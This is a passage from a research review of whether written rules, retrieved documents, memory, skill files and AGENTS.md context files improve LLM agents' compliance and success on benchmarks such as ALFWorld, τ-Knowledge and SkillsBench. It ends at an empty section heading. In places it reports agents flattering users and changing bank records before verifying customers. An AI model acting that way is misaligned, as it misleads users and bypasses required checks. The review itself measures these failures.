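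In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), a chatbot that helped people reflect also followed none of the rules about its general manner, such as not being overly agreeable. Every rule it did follow was specific enough for someone to check, although it broke some checkable rules too. A second study used a stronger warning against praise, and the share of turns with praise fell from 84% to 52%. The participants also changed, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. For a planning agent, "verify preconditions before acting" resembles a rule about manner, while "be at the fridge before opening it" is a rule a program can check.

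*TellOnce* (2026) compares written rules with the same rules plus a program that checks the agent's work and has it corrected. The rules come from users' earlier corrections of coding agents. On one benchmark, the three models tested had violation rates of 49.8%, 55.5% and 84.7% with the relevant rules as text, and 34.7%, 39.2% and 68.8% when checking and correction were added. On a second benchmark, written rules were enough for most tasks, and the checks lowered the already fairly low violation rates by at most 2.7 points.

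### Why success can rise without more executable actions

The studies by Yuan and colleagues and by Zhao, Wang and colleagues also measured different things. A written rule can raise the success rate by helping an agent on some tasks, even if the agent often ignores it on others. The violation rate is stricter, because an episode counts as a violation if the agent breaks the rule even once. In ScienceWorld, one early mistake with the "focus" command can also end the episode, so an agent that follows the rule most of the time may still do badly.

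Rules may also help an agent for reasons unrelated to preconditions. Half of RPMS's net gain from rules (10 of 20 tasks) came from tasks that involve finding one object and putting it somewhere. These tasks don't involve the surprising rules about heating and cooling, but they require a lot of searching, and the manual lists the likely places for each kind of object. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a fixed search order and one observed fact about each place are enough to solve ALFWorld. The manual's search advice may have contributed more to these results than its preconditions.

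*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) shows that ALFWorld success can rise without better compliance with preconditions. It compares two trained agents. The one that learned to explore more efficiently completed 95.3% of tasks, compared with 89.1% for the other, and used about 16% fewer actions. It also revisited places much less often (18.9% compared with 31.5%). Both agents' actions met their preconditions nearly all the time, but the less successful agent had a slightly higher rate.

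That improvement came from training rather than written rules, but rules can have a similar effect. In Singh and colleagues' 2022 tests of ProgPrompt, precondition checks in the example plans raised the success rate by 6 to 12 points and changed executability by 3 points at most. The prompt-only results for *KnowAgent* and the rules-only results for RPMS fit the same pattern but can't confirm it. Confirming it would require running the agent on the same tasks with and without the rules, keeping the tracked state the same, and counting the rejected actions.

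## Does retrieval bring the right rule into the prompt?

An agent that retrieves its rules can fail because the search misses the right rule or because the agent reads the rule and still acts wrongly. To tell these failures apart, researchers need tasks for which they know which documents the agent should have read.

### Rules spread across a bank's documents

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) presents such a test, set in a simulated bank. Lim and colleagues later used it to test their skill files. Its 97 tasks require an average of 18.6 of the bank's 698 documents and 9.5 tool calls each, and the longest requires 33 calls. The agent starts with 14 tools. Another 51 appear only in the documents, so an agent that misses the right document can't carry out the operation. A run succeeds only if the final database is correct.

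In one task, a customer wants to close a savings account, open a business account, close a checking account and open a new savings account, in that order. The bank does not open business accounts for anyone who has a closed account, so the agent has to open the business account before closing anything. The bank also requires customers to have held an account for 14 days before they open a savings account. Closing the checking account would leave this customer with only a 12-day-old account, so the agent has to open the new savings account first. The two rules are in separate documents about opening accounts, so a search based on the customer's first request, to close an account, would probably miss both.

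Each task comes with a list of the documents it requires. Two reviewers who had not written the task checked that these documents were sufficient. Shi and colleagues used these lists to compare agents that had the required documents in their prompts with agents that had to search for them. The searching agents used embedding search with one of two models, keyword search, or a terminal where they explored the documents as files.

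| Model | Required documents supplied | Agent searches (worst to best method) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.7% | 17.8% to 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.3% | 18.6% to 20.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 33.8% | 16.8% to 22.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.3% | 12.9% to 15.7% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 32.7% | 23.5% to 25.5% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 15.7% | 8.3% to 12.4% |

Claude 4.5 Opus scored 15 to 22 points lower when it had to search for the rules than when every required rule was already in the prompt. Even with the rules in the prompt, it fell 60 points short of a perfect score. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning lost only 7 to 9 points when it had to search, perhaps because it searched more often (18.5 times per task, compared with 8.7 for Opus).

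Agents succeed less often when they search than when they are given only the documents they need, partly because searching makes them read irrelevant ones too. Shi and colleagues also put all 698 documents in the prompt of the models that could fit them. The best success rate was about 12%, even though the prompt contained every rule. GPT-5.2 did about twice as well when it searched. With no documents, the average was about 2%, which matches the share of tasks made up by the two that test whether an agent admits it can't find an answer.

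The searches missed many of the required documents. With one of the embedding models, Claude 4.5 Opus retrieved an average of 57% of the documents required for a task, while GPT-5.2 without reasoning retrieved only 28% using the same search program. The agents write their own queries, so the results depend on an agent's skill at searching as well as on the search program. Terminal search had the highest average success rate, but it didn't consistently find more of the required documents. Shi and colleagues suggest that agents using it read the documents more strategically.

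### Why the right documents are not enough

One reason for the low scores is that a single wrong change usually makes the final database wrong. If errors were independent, an agent that got 90% of its tool calls right would complete about 37% of tasks with 9.5 calls. The better models had a success rate close to that when given the documents, so an agent could apply most rules correctly and still fail most tasks.

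The rules also interact. In one task, a customer wants the savings account with the highest interest rate. Some documents advertise a bonus rate for customers who also take out a particular credit card, and many agents recommended that combination, although a different savings account paid more without any bonus. An agent can have the documents for both options in its prompt and still fail to compare them.

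Shi and colleagues used language models to explain the failed runs and sort the explanations into groups. About 14.5% of failures involved interactions of this kind, 5% doing things in the wrong order, and 4% believing a customer's claim without checking it. Another 23% involved inefficient searching or unwarranted assumptions, such as assuming that a question about referral bonuses concerned credit cards. These groups cover less than half the failures and combine runs with and without supplied documents, so they give only a rough idea of what goes wrong after an agent has found the right rule.

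Agents were also inconsistent. With the documents supplied, Claude 4.5 Opus completed 39.7% of tasks on a single attempt but only 26.8% on all four attempts. So on some tasks it applied the rules correctly in one run and failed in another with the same text in its prompt.

### Newer models

Top scores have roughly doubled since the benchmark's release in March 2026. Sierra, the customer-service company that developed it, reported in a later update, *τ-knowledge*, that GPT-5.5 completed 37.4% of tasks, compared with 25.5% for the best model at launch. Sierra let each model choose between keyword search, embedding search and a terminal. By December 2026, the top three models in Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* were Qwen3.8 Max (51.3%), Grok 4.6 (50.7%) and Muse Spark 1.3 (50.5%). That ranking may not include all the latest models because, according to its *AI Model & API Providers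 Analysis*, Artificial Analysis replaced the benchmark in its main index in September 2026.

These figures are only roughly comparable because they come from different set-ups. Pinecone (2026), a company that sells search software for agents, quotes 46.4% for GPT-5.5 from the benchmark's public leaderboard, nine points above the figure in Sierra's update. By default, Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI tests, lets agents search the bank's documents only for matching text.

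Some of the progress comes from better searching. Sierra reports that GPT-5.5 searched 9.1 times per task, compared with 19.4 for GPT-5.2, because its queries were more precise. The strongest agents also searched again when the conversation changed. If a customer became frustrated, for example, GPT-5.5 looked up the procedure for transferring the customer to a human, while weaker models continued with their original plan.

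Better searching probably can't explain all of the progress, though. GPT-5.2 completed only 33% of tasks when it was given every required document, and GPT-5.5 completed more than that while finding the documents itself. GPT-5.5 must also be better at applying the rules, unless the change in set-up accounts for the difference.

Pinecone tested whether preparing the documents in advance would help, using its product that organises a company's documents into a store agents can query. GPT-5.5 completed 47.4% of tasks with the store, one point more than without it, or one extra task out of 97. The older GPT-5.2 improved from 32.2% to 36.1%. The clearer benefit was cost, which fell from $2.00 to $0.52 per task for GPT-5.5. Pinecone has an interest in showing that its product helps, but even its own figures suggest that easier access to the documents adds little to a strong model's success.

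### Skill files with good and poor retrieval

If a search often misses the right rule, a developer could put the most important rules in every prompt as well. Lim and colleagues tested this on the bank's 97 tasks with three agents:

- The baseline agent has only the benchmark's standard prompt.
- The declarative agent also has three skill files, which cover banking procedures, customer interaction and searching.
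- The imperative agent runs inside a state machine, a program that moves it through fixed phases such as verification, planning and execution. In each phase, it gets a short instruction and can use only some of the tools.

Each agent ran with five models, once with the required documents supplied and once with embedding search. DeepSeek-V4-Pro simulated the customer in all 30 conditions. The table shows success rates.

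| Model | Supplied: baseline | Supplied: skill files | Supplied: state machine | Search: baseline | Search: skill files | Search: state machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.7% | 49.5% | 38.8% | 14.7% | 18.9% | 13.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 46.2% | 48.4% | 20.0% | 21.1% | 20.0% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 28.1% | 28.1% | 14.7% | 5.2% | 10.4% | 6.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.0% | 15.6% | 5.3% | 6.2% | 6.2% | 4.2% |
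| Qwen3.5-Flash | 20.8% | 17.7% | 18.8% | 7.3% | 14.6% | 9.4% |

The baseline agent's success rate was about 24 points lower on average when it had to search for the documents than when they were supplied. The skill files had a much smaller effect, lowering the success rate by an average of 2.7 points when the documents were supplied and raising it by 3.1 points when the agent had to search.

Because all the agents attempted the same tasks, Lim and colleagues could use a paired test. It ignores the tasks that both agents passed or both failed, and counts which agent won each of the others. Over all ten combinations of model and retrieval, the agent with skill files won 73 of these disputed tasks and the baseline won 71, so the files made no difference overall. The results differed by type of retrieval:

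| Retrieval | Won with skill files | Won by baseline | Win rate with skill files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required documents supplied | 36 | 49 | 42.4% |
| Embedding search | 37 | 22 | 62.7% |

Neither row is statistically significant by itself (p = 0.19 and p = 0.067), but the difference between them is (p = 0.016). The last p-value may be too low because the calculation treats the five models' results on the same 97 tasks as independent, although a task that suits the skill files could produce wins for several models at once.

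### Did the rules replace missing information?

Lim and colleagues conclude that skill files make up for information the agent lacks but add little when the agent already has that information. This is plausible, because if the agent's search missed a document, the file on banking procedures could still supply some of the document's content.

However, the win rate rose with search because the agent with skill files lost fewer disputed tasks. Its losses fell from 49 with the documents supplied to 22 with search, while its wins barely changed, from 36 to 37. The baseline agents' scores correspond to about 163 successful runs with the documents supplied and 52 with search, so there were far fewer successes that the skill files could turn into failures. If the files mainly filled gaps left by the search, we would expect the agent to win more tasks when the search was poor. The files may still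 have helped, because random wins should also become rarer when tasks are harder to complete, yet the number of wins held steady.

The state machine's results follow the same pattern. It won 22 disputed tasks and lost 95 with the documents supplied, compared with 24 wins and 37 losses with search. It contains much less procedural text than the skill files, so missing information is a less plausible explanation for its improvement.

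The accuracy of individual actions also fits the substitution theory poorly. Lim and colleagues measured how often the tool calls that changed the bank's records had the correct arguments. Skill files raised this rate by 1 to 11 points in all ten combinations of model and retrieval setting (p = 0.002). The average gain was almost the same with the documents supplied (4.7 points) as with search (4.6 points), so the files helped even when the needed documents were already in the prompt, perhaps because the files state the requirements more compactly.

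More accurate arguments didn't raise the overall success rate, because the median task requires eight changes to the records and all of them must be right. Correcting one of three mistakes improves argument accuracy, but the task still fails.

About a third of the text in the skill files explains how to search, so the files may have helped by improving the agents' queries rather than by supplying information the queries missed. Lim and colleagues didn't test the three files separately or record which documents each search returned, so we can't tell from their data which explanation is right. A clearer test would be to give agents only the file on banking procedures and check whether it helped most on tasks where the search had missed the corresponding document.

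The study also ran each agent only once per task in each condition. When the researchers repeated one condition (DeepSeek-V4-Pro with skill files and supplied documents), the success rate was 45.1% instead of 48.4%. That difference of about three tasks is larger than most of the average effects. The study tested only one search program, which used a small embedding model, so a better search program might give different results.

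### Where the program checks the rule

The state machine did worse than the baseline overall, winning 46 disputed tasks and losing 132. With the documents supplied, it significantly lowered success for four of the five models. It also reduced argument accuracy in nine of the ten combinations, by as much as 35 points. It usually also cost more, because agents repeatedly retried failed calls. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro and search, for example, a task cost 7.2 cents with the state machine and 2.2 cents with the baseline.

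Lim and colleagues designed the state machine partly to stop agents from changing records before verifying the customer's identity. But the program checks for verification only when it chooses the next phase. If it puts the agent in the wrong phase, the agent can still make an unauthorised change. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro and supplied documents, the agent made an unauthorised change in 4.4% of tasks, compared with 4.3% for the baseline.

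The next test removed the phases and added one check to the baseline agent. If the agent tries to change a record before verifying the customer, the program intercepts the tool call and asks the agent to verify first. None of the 467 changes in this test were unauthorised. The success rate was 49.0%, statistically indistinguishable from the baseline's 46.2%, and the cost rose from 0.9 cents to 2.2 cents per task. This check is a guard in the usual sense, and it worked because it examined the agent's action instead of relying on the program's inference about what the agent was doing. The test covered only one model, which rarely broke the rule even without the check.

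Skill files reduced unauthorised changes when the baseline agent made them often. With supplied documents, they cut the share of tasks in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made unauthorised changes from 41.7% to 15.6%. With search, they cut Haiku's rate from 12.5% to 1.0% and Qwen3.5-Flash's from 14.6% to 3.1%. In the other seven combinations of model and setting, the baseline rates were about 10% or lower and the files made no significant difference. Haiku's success rate with supplied documents also fell, from 25.0% to 15.6%, which was the only significant effect of the skill files on any single model's success rate.

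The model playing the simulated customer can affect these rates as much as the rules do. With supplied documents, the baseline Qwen agent made unauthorised changes in 32.0% of tasks when GPT-4o mini played the customer, but in only 10.4% when DeepSeek-V4-Pro did. Skill files appeared to help greatly with GPT-4o mini as the customer, but not at all with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Lim and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o mini, the weaker simulator, didn't take the conversation through verification properly, so more agents made changes without verification.

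### When a retrieved memory is the wrong one

A retrieved record of an earlier attempt can be accurate but not fit the current situation. Yuan and colleagues measured how much such records help or harm by switching RPMS's 233-entry memory on and off. The table shows how many ALFWorld tasks Llama 3.1 8B completed.

| Type of task | Tasks | No rules or memory | Memory only | Rules and memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
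| Place one object | 24 | 8 | 17 | 19 |
| Clean and place | 31 | 9 | 12 | 17 |
| Heat and place | 23 | 7 | 6 | 15 |
| Cool and place | 21 | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| Place two objects | 17 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Examine under a lamp | 18 | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| All | 134 | 48 | 55 | 80 |

Memory alone raised the overall success rate only from 35.8% to 41.0%, but its effect varied widely by task type. Success rose from 33.3% to 70.8% on tasks that involve placing one object, and fell from 55.6% to 11.1% on tasks that involve examining an object under a lamp. There were only 18 lamp tasks, but a drop from ten successes to two is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

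Yuan and colleagues blame the failures on the lamp tasks on memories that the program had not filtered. But they report that switching off the filter that checks the agent's hand lowered the memory-only agent's success by 3.7 points, so that filter was apparently on during the lamp tasks. The check is coarse and may let too many unsuitable memories through.

Adding memory to the rules helped only when the program also resolved conflicts between them. With rules alone, the agent completed 68 tasks (50.7%).

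| How the program handles a memory that conflicts with a rule | Tasks completed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it unchanged | 64 | 47.8% |
| Adds a warning | 71 | 53.0% |
| Deletes it if it breaks a rule | 74 | 55.2% |
| Deletes clear conflicts and adds warnings to possible ones | 80 | 59.7% |

Retrieving memories without handling conflicts was slightly worse than retrieving nothing. The full method completed 16 more tasks than that version and 12 more than rules alone. However, the agent completed fewer cooling tasks with the full method (10) than with rules alone (13), which Yuan and colleagues attribute to a conflict between the rules and stored lessons about failures.

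The evidence that memory adds anything to the rules is weak. In the paired test, the agent with rules and memory completed 28 tasks that the rules-only agent failed, and failed 25 that the rules-only agent completed (p = 0.783). This test used the version that only adds warnings, because Yuan and colleagues hadn't collected task-by-task results for the full method. A gain of 12 tasks would be significant only if the full method and the rules-only agent had different outcomes on about 30 tasks or fewer, and the tested version differed from the rules-only agent on 53.

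Yuan and colleagues reply that memory is supposed to make the rules more effective, not to solve extra tasks by itself. They point out that the full system scored 6 points lower with the hand check switched off. This shows that unsuitable memories do harm, but only a comparison of the full system with rules alone could show that suitable ones help.

As the memory store grew from 233 entries to 449, success rose only slightly, from 38.8% to 42.5% with memory alone and from 53.0% to 56.0% with memory and rules. Neither gain exceeds five tasks. Differences of this size may be noise, since the main results report 41.0%, three tasks more than the 38.8% here, for what seems to be the same agent and memory.

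On ScienceWorld, memory raised the average score from 44.9 to 46.0 without rules and from 51.3 to 54.0 with them. Yuan and colleagues suggest that memory helps less there because longer tasks and a noisier score make it harder to identify which part of an earlier attempt is worth storing.

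## Do stronger models still gain from being given rules?

Much of the evidence for written rules comes from small or old models. When Yuan and colleagues tested RPMS's rules without its memory, they did so only on Llama 3.1 8B in ALFWorld, and *KnowAgent*'s prompt-only test used Llama 2. A stronger model may follow a rule more reliably, but it may also already know what the rule says and so not need it.

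### Planning from written definitions

Corrêa and colleagues studied the first question by giving models the complete rules of an environment. Each prompt contained the two PDDL files for a task, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. The model had to write a whole plan without tools, and a validation program checked every action. There were 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains, such as stacking blocks and transporting goods. The classical planners had up to 30 minutes for each task.

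| System | Tasks solved, original names | Tasks solved, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

For the last column, the researchers replaced every name of an action, relation or object with a random string. With the original names, a model can infer from general knowledge that a block must be clear before anyone picks it up, so it might plan sensibly without using the written preconditions. If the action is called "xq7" and the relation "vb2", the model can get the action's requirements only from its written definition. The rules don't change, so a classical planner solves exactly the same tasks. The drop in a model's score therefore indicates how much it relied on familiar words.

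GPT-4.1 seems to have relied on them completely, and GPT-5 lost about a quarter of its solved tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 6%. It sometimes recognised the well-known puzzle behind the random strings, so it could still have used plans it had seen in training. But it did so in only four of the eight domains, and it solved seven fewer tasks in those four and seven fewer in the other four, so recognising the puzzle doesn't explain its strong results.

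These plans also had to be executable from start to finish, and some valid ones had more than 200 steps. With an independent 1% chance of error at each step, only about 13% of 200-step plans would be valid. The strongest models can evidently apply written preconditions over a long plan, but they need far more computing power than a classical planner, which typically finishes in seconds on one processor core.

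Only a few years ago, as Corrêa and colleagues recount, several influential studies concluded that language models could not plan, even on problems with at most five blocks and sixteen steps. Early models failed almost completely when names were scrambled. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) reports a smaller decline for Qwen 2.5-72B, which was given the same 40 block-stacking problems with more and more of the actions and relations renamed. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the original names to 47.5% with half of them replaced and 40.0% with all of them replaced. The model never declined to answer, but as more names were replaced, it wrote more plans with malformed or inapplicable actions.

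### Acting without checking the state

Corrêa and colleagues' models knew the full starting state and wrote their plans in advance, but a planning agent usually has to act one step at a time. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) compared the two situations. The paper's 50 tasks, ten of which had no solution, were written in English and included each action's requirements and effects. A hidden PDDL model was used to judge the results.

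The best system solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote a complete plan, but no agent solved more than 40% when it acted through tools. An inapplicable action ended the episode, which is stricter than ALFWorld, where the response is only "Nothing happens". But the agent could look up the rules and the current state at any time, and it had enough calls to check the state before every step of the shortest plan. It could also have written a complete plan and then carried it out, and the paper proves that an agent doing this would succeed at least as often as the planner it copied.

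The agents changed the state far more often than they inspected it, and most failed episodes ended when an agent violated a precondition. Adding a critic or a memory of past mistakes to a ReAct agent did not help. The four models included at least one old one, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so the 40% figure is weak evidence about current models. But the gap between planning and acting has a familiar cause, which is that an agent can break a rule it understands when it has lost track of its situation.

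### Fewer failures on a nearly solved benchmark

RPMS gives an agent the rules and a record of its situation. Yuan and colleagues ran the full system on three models. The table shows the number of failures on ALFWorld's 134 unfamiliar tasks.

| Model | Failures without RPMS | Failures with RPMS | Gain in success rate | Fall in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86 | 54 | 23.9 points | 37% |
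| Llama 3.1 70B | 37 | 16 | 15.7 points | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18 | 2 | 11.9 points | 89% |

As the models get stronger, the gain in percentage points halves, but the share of failures removed more than doubles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 86.6% of the tasks without help, so it could not have gained more than 13.4 points. Both trends would appear if a weak model failed for many reasons, such as repeating itself or losing track of the goal, while a strong model failed mainly because it lacked information about how the commands work. The manual would then help the strong model on fewer tasks but prevent a larger share of its failures.

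The gain for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is unlikely to be due to chance. Yuan and colleagues don't report results for each task, but the model failed only two tasks with RPMS, so it completed at most two tasks only without RPMS. In that worst case, it would have completed 18 tasks only with RPMS, and a split that uneven would have a probability of about 0.0004 if RPMS made no difference.

A benchmark this close to its ceiling can show that the added text filled gaps in a strong model, but it provides little evidence about whether the next model would benefit. A model that completed 97% of the tasks unaided would fail only four, too few for any system to demonstrate a reliable improvement. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the rules accounted for 20 of the 32 extra tasks, but Yuan and colleagues report no rules-only test for the two larger models, so how much of their benefit came from the rules is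 unknown. In the tests of MetaAct, written rules didn't raise the score of any of the three models.

### Skill files on harder tasks

In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested skill files on tasks that leave strong models more room to improve. The benchmark's 87 tasks cover fields such as natural science, finance and cybersecurity, and most would take a human specialist more than an hour. They tested 18 configurations, each pairing a model with a harness (the program that runs the model in a loop and gives it tools). Every configuration attempted each task three times without skills and three times with skills that people had selected. The instructions never named a skill, so the agent had to find the right one itself.

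The average success rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every configuration improved. The researchers also tested three of the configurations with skills that the model had written for itself.

| Configuration | No skills | Human-curated skills | Self-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 61.2% (+18.2) | 34.9% (−8.1) |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 66.5% (+19.7) | 35.5% (−11.3) |
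| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 60.8% (+24.8) | 24.5% (−11.5) |

These are large gains for some of the best models of mid-2026. Across the 18 configurations, those that scored higher without skills did not tend to gain less from them. The correlation between the score without skills and the gain is −0.03 (calculated from the published scores). Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had both the lowest score without skills and the smallest gain, 4.1 points.

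The size of the average gain is less informative about ordinary work, because the benchmark's reviewers rejected tasks that an agent could solve without guidance and tasks where skills made no measurable difference. This selection makes an average gain more likely, but it doesn't explain why strong models gained as much as weak ones.

In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on the same 87 tasks with three models in each of three harnesses. They told the agents to use the skills. The table shows success rates without and with the skills.

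| Harness | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 42.1% → 54.0% | 34.1% → 44.4% | 2.3% → 6.9% |
| OpenClaw | 30.7% → 47.9% | 35.6% → 50.2% | 3.4% → 17.2% |
| OpenCode | 24.1% → 43.7% | 36.4% → 48.3% | 13.4% → 24.5% |

GPT-5.5 started higher than Qwen3.5-27B but still gained more in every harness. However, it gained 11.9 points in Codex, compared with 19.7 in Li, Liu and colleagues' test of the same model, harness and tasks. The effect of a set of skills can evidently vary by several points even when the model and harness are nominally the same.

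An exam-scheduling task shows how a stronger model can make better use of imperfect advice. The skills recommended integer programming, an exact but demanding method. In Codex, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved the task in all three runs without the skills and ran out of time in all three with them. GPT-5.5 succeeded in all three runs with the skills. In one of these, the system terminated the integer-programming solver, and GPT-5.5 switched to a simpler method that the task also allowed.

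### Why self-written skills didn't help

To produce the self-written skills, the model first read the task and wrote skill files for it, with instructions not to solve it. A fresh session then attempted the task with only those files. The model therefore had no results to learn from when it wrote the skills, unlike the agents in *ExpeL* and ACE, which wrote their lessons after seeing attempts succeed or fail.

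Li, Liu and colleagues examined a small sample of runs to find out what went wrong. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs they examined, the agent never opened or mentioned the files. Unread files should not change the score, so much of the drop in those two configurations remains unexplained. In Claude Code, both stages shared a single run, and writing the skills sometimes left no time for the task.

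Some of the files that agents read did harm. In a task to calculate an object's mass from a 3D scan, the model's skill file listed the coordinates as millimetres. The solving agent converted the units without checking, and its answer was wrong by a factor of about 1,000. The example is weak evidence, though, because a later version of the benchmark's checker also accepted answers that treated the coordinates as millimetres.

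A model that writes instructions before trying a task can only write down what it already knows or can work out, so there was little reason to expect a gain. Skills from a better-informed source can help. In *Learning by Doing*, Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026) had a strong model attempt a set of tasks and turned its verified runs into skills for three weaker models. The weaker models' success rates rose by 4.5 to 18.8 points, mostly from tasks the strong model had solved. The researchers work for Zep, which sells this service. Because the weaker models attempted the same tasks as the strong one, the main tests don't show whether the skills would help with new tasks.

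### Context files for coding agents

Software developers often put instructions for coding agents in a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads at the start of every session. These files typically describe the project's layout, tools and coding conventions. More than 60,000 public code repositories have one.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether context files help agents fix bugs and add features. They used 300 tasks from popular Python projects and 138 from twelve lesser-known projects whose developers had written context files. The four models included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

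Compared with having no file, files written by a language model lowered the average success rate by 0.5% on the popular projects and 2% on the others, while developers' own files raised it by 2.4%. None of these differences is statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the model-written ones (p = 0.038). The model-written files raised costs by 20% to 23%, and the developers' files by up to 19%.

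The agents did follow the files. When a file mentioned the Python tool uv, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when no file mentioned it. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which explains much of the extra cost. But descriptions of a project's layout didn't help them find the relevant files sooner.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a smaller test with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks and GPT-5.5 attempted 17, with three attempts per task under each of three conditions.

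| Model | No file | Whole file in every prompt | Documents to read when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

The differences are small, but the test was also small, and Khatri calculates that it would have detected a true difference of 30 points only 57% of the time. The near misses are more informative. In these runs the agent usually had the facts it needed but made a mistake in the design or the code. For example, one task required the program to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that tried again after a failure. The project's context file would not have corrected that choice.

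One warning did change how an agent worked. The file for the opshin project includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the full suite 3.7 times per attempt on average without the file and 2.4 times with the file in every prompt. The average attempt also fell from 45 minutes to about 34. The reduction is based on only five tasks and isn't statistically significant, but it is expected, because without the warning the agent could learn how long the tests take only by waiting for them.

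Other studies of context files have had mixed results. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) lists evaluations in which the files improved success, shortened runs or made no measurable difference. It also cites ContextCov, a system that turns the instructions in AGENTS.md into automatic checks. Agents followed 88.3% of the rules when the checks were on and 67.0% when the same rules were only in the prompt.

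These tests check whether the code works, so they can fail to measure whether a context file serves its main purpose. For example, a developer may want every function named in a certain style, and code that ignores the style can still pass them all. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore recommend context files for unusual requirements, but not as a general way to improve performance.

### Do rules help when the model can't infer them?

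Rules may help a strong model mainly when they contain information it doesn't know and can't easily discover, which would reconcile these results. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5 can't guess how ALFWorld's "heat" command works. A coding agent, by contrast, can learn a project's layout by listing its folders, and it knows the common Python tools from training.

SkillsBench's results by subject support this. Skills added 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics, which models know well from their training. The skills that helped most contained details such as good default settings, quirks of a data source and the exact file format required. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) found a similar benefit when agents tried to improve machine-learning systems on 20 scientific benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6's average improvement over the starting system rose from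 10.4% to 20.1% with skills, and GPT-5.4's rose from 4.4% to 8.1%. With skills, the agents tried more varied methods that suited the scientific problem.

The evidence from financial tasks is more mixed. *FinSkillBench* (2026) reports the largest gains on tasks where agents scored poorly without skills, and little or no gain where they already scored well. But a low score leaves more room for improvement, whatever the reason. The most useful skills contained programs for complicated calculations, so some of the gain came from a better tool rather than from new information.

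In the same experiment, skills raised GPT-4.1's score from 0.330 to 0.735, but GPT-5.4's only from 0.430 to 0.520. *Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026) traced much of this contrast to false time-outs, which affected 61% of GPT-5.4's attempts to run the skills' programs. After corrections for the time-outs and some scoring problems, GPT-5.4 scored 0.680 with skills. The six best models were then within 0.10 of one another, and the skills had removed most of the difference in score between expensive and cheap models.

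Missing information can't be the whole explanation, because the weakest models often gained least. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen3.5-27B presumably lacked at least as much information as the stronger models, but they were worse at using it. A simple model of the gain includes both factors:

gain ≈ m · u − h

Here m is the share of tasks the model fails because it lacks the information, u is the probability it succeeds on such a task once it has the information, and h is the share of tasks it fails only because of the added text. As models improve, m should fall and u should rise. If the added text does no harm (h = 0), the gain is m × u. With invented numbers, a weak model with m = 60% and u = 20% gains 12 points, a better one with m = 40% and u = 60% gains 24, and a very strong one with m = 10% and u = 95% gains 9.5. The gain can therefore rise and then fall as models get stronger, which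 would also hide any simple correlation between strength and gain.

These studies mostly infer what a model lacked from whether the rules helped. A better test would first ask the model, without showing it the rules, what each action requires. If rules help by supplying missing knowledge, most of the later gain should come from the rules the model got wrong. This test would also separate missing knowledge from cases like MetaAct's thermometer rule, which agents read and broke anyway.

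### Results from the GPT-6 models

The few results for OpenAI's GPT-6 models suggest that they gain less. *ScienceCUA* (2026) tested agents that operate six scientific computer programs. A library of skills and reference documents, which the system had revised through practice, raised GPT-6 Astra's average success rate from 75.2% to 77.3%. This removed less than a tenth of the model's failures. Without the library, it failed nearly a quarter of the tasks, so it had room to improve more. The library may have lacked what the model needed, or the remaining failures may have had other causes, such as misreading the screen.

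*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) measured how often agents consult their skills when they run research experiments and learn from the results. The older open model gpt-oss-120b retrieved 6.4 to 7.1 skills per prompt, compared with 1.2 to 1.9 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.5 to 0.6 for GPT-6 Sol. Better management of the skill library also improved gpt-oss-120b's results more than those of the GPT-6 models. The GPT-6 models mostly chose skills that warned against known failures, while about half of the skills gpt-oss-120b chose suggested new ways to raise the score.

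GPT-6 Sol may retrieve so few skills because they add little to what it can already do, or it may fail to retrieve some that would help. Putting the same skills directly into each model's prompt would help distinguish these possibilities by removing the model's choice of what to retrieve.

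## When added rules make plans worse

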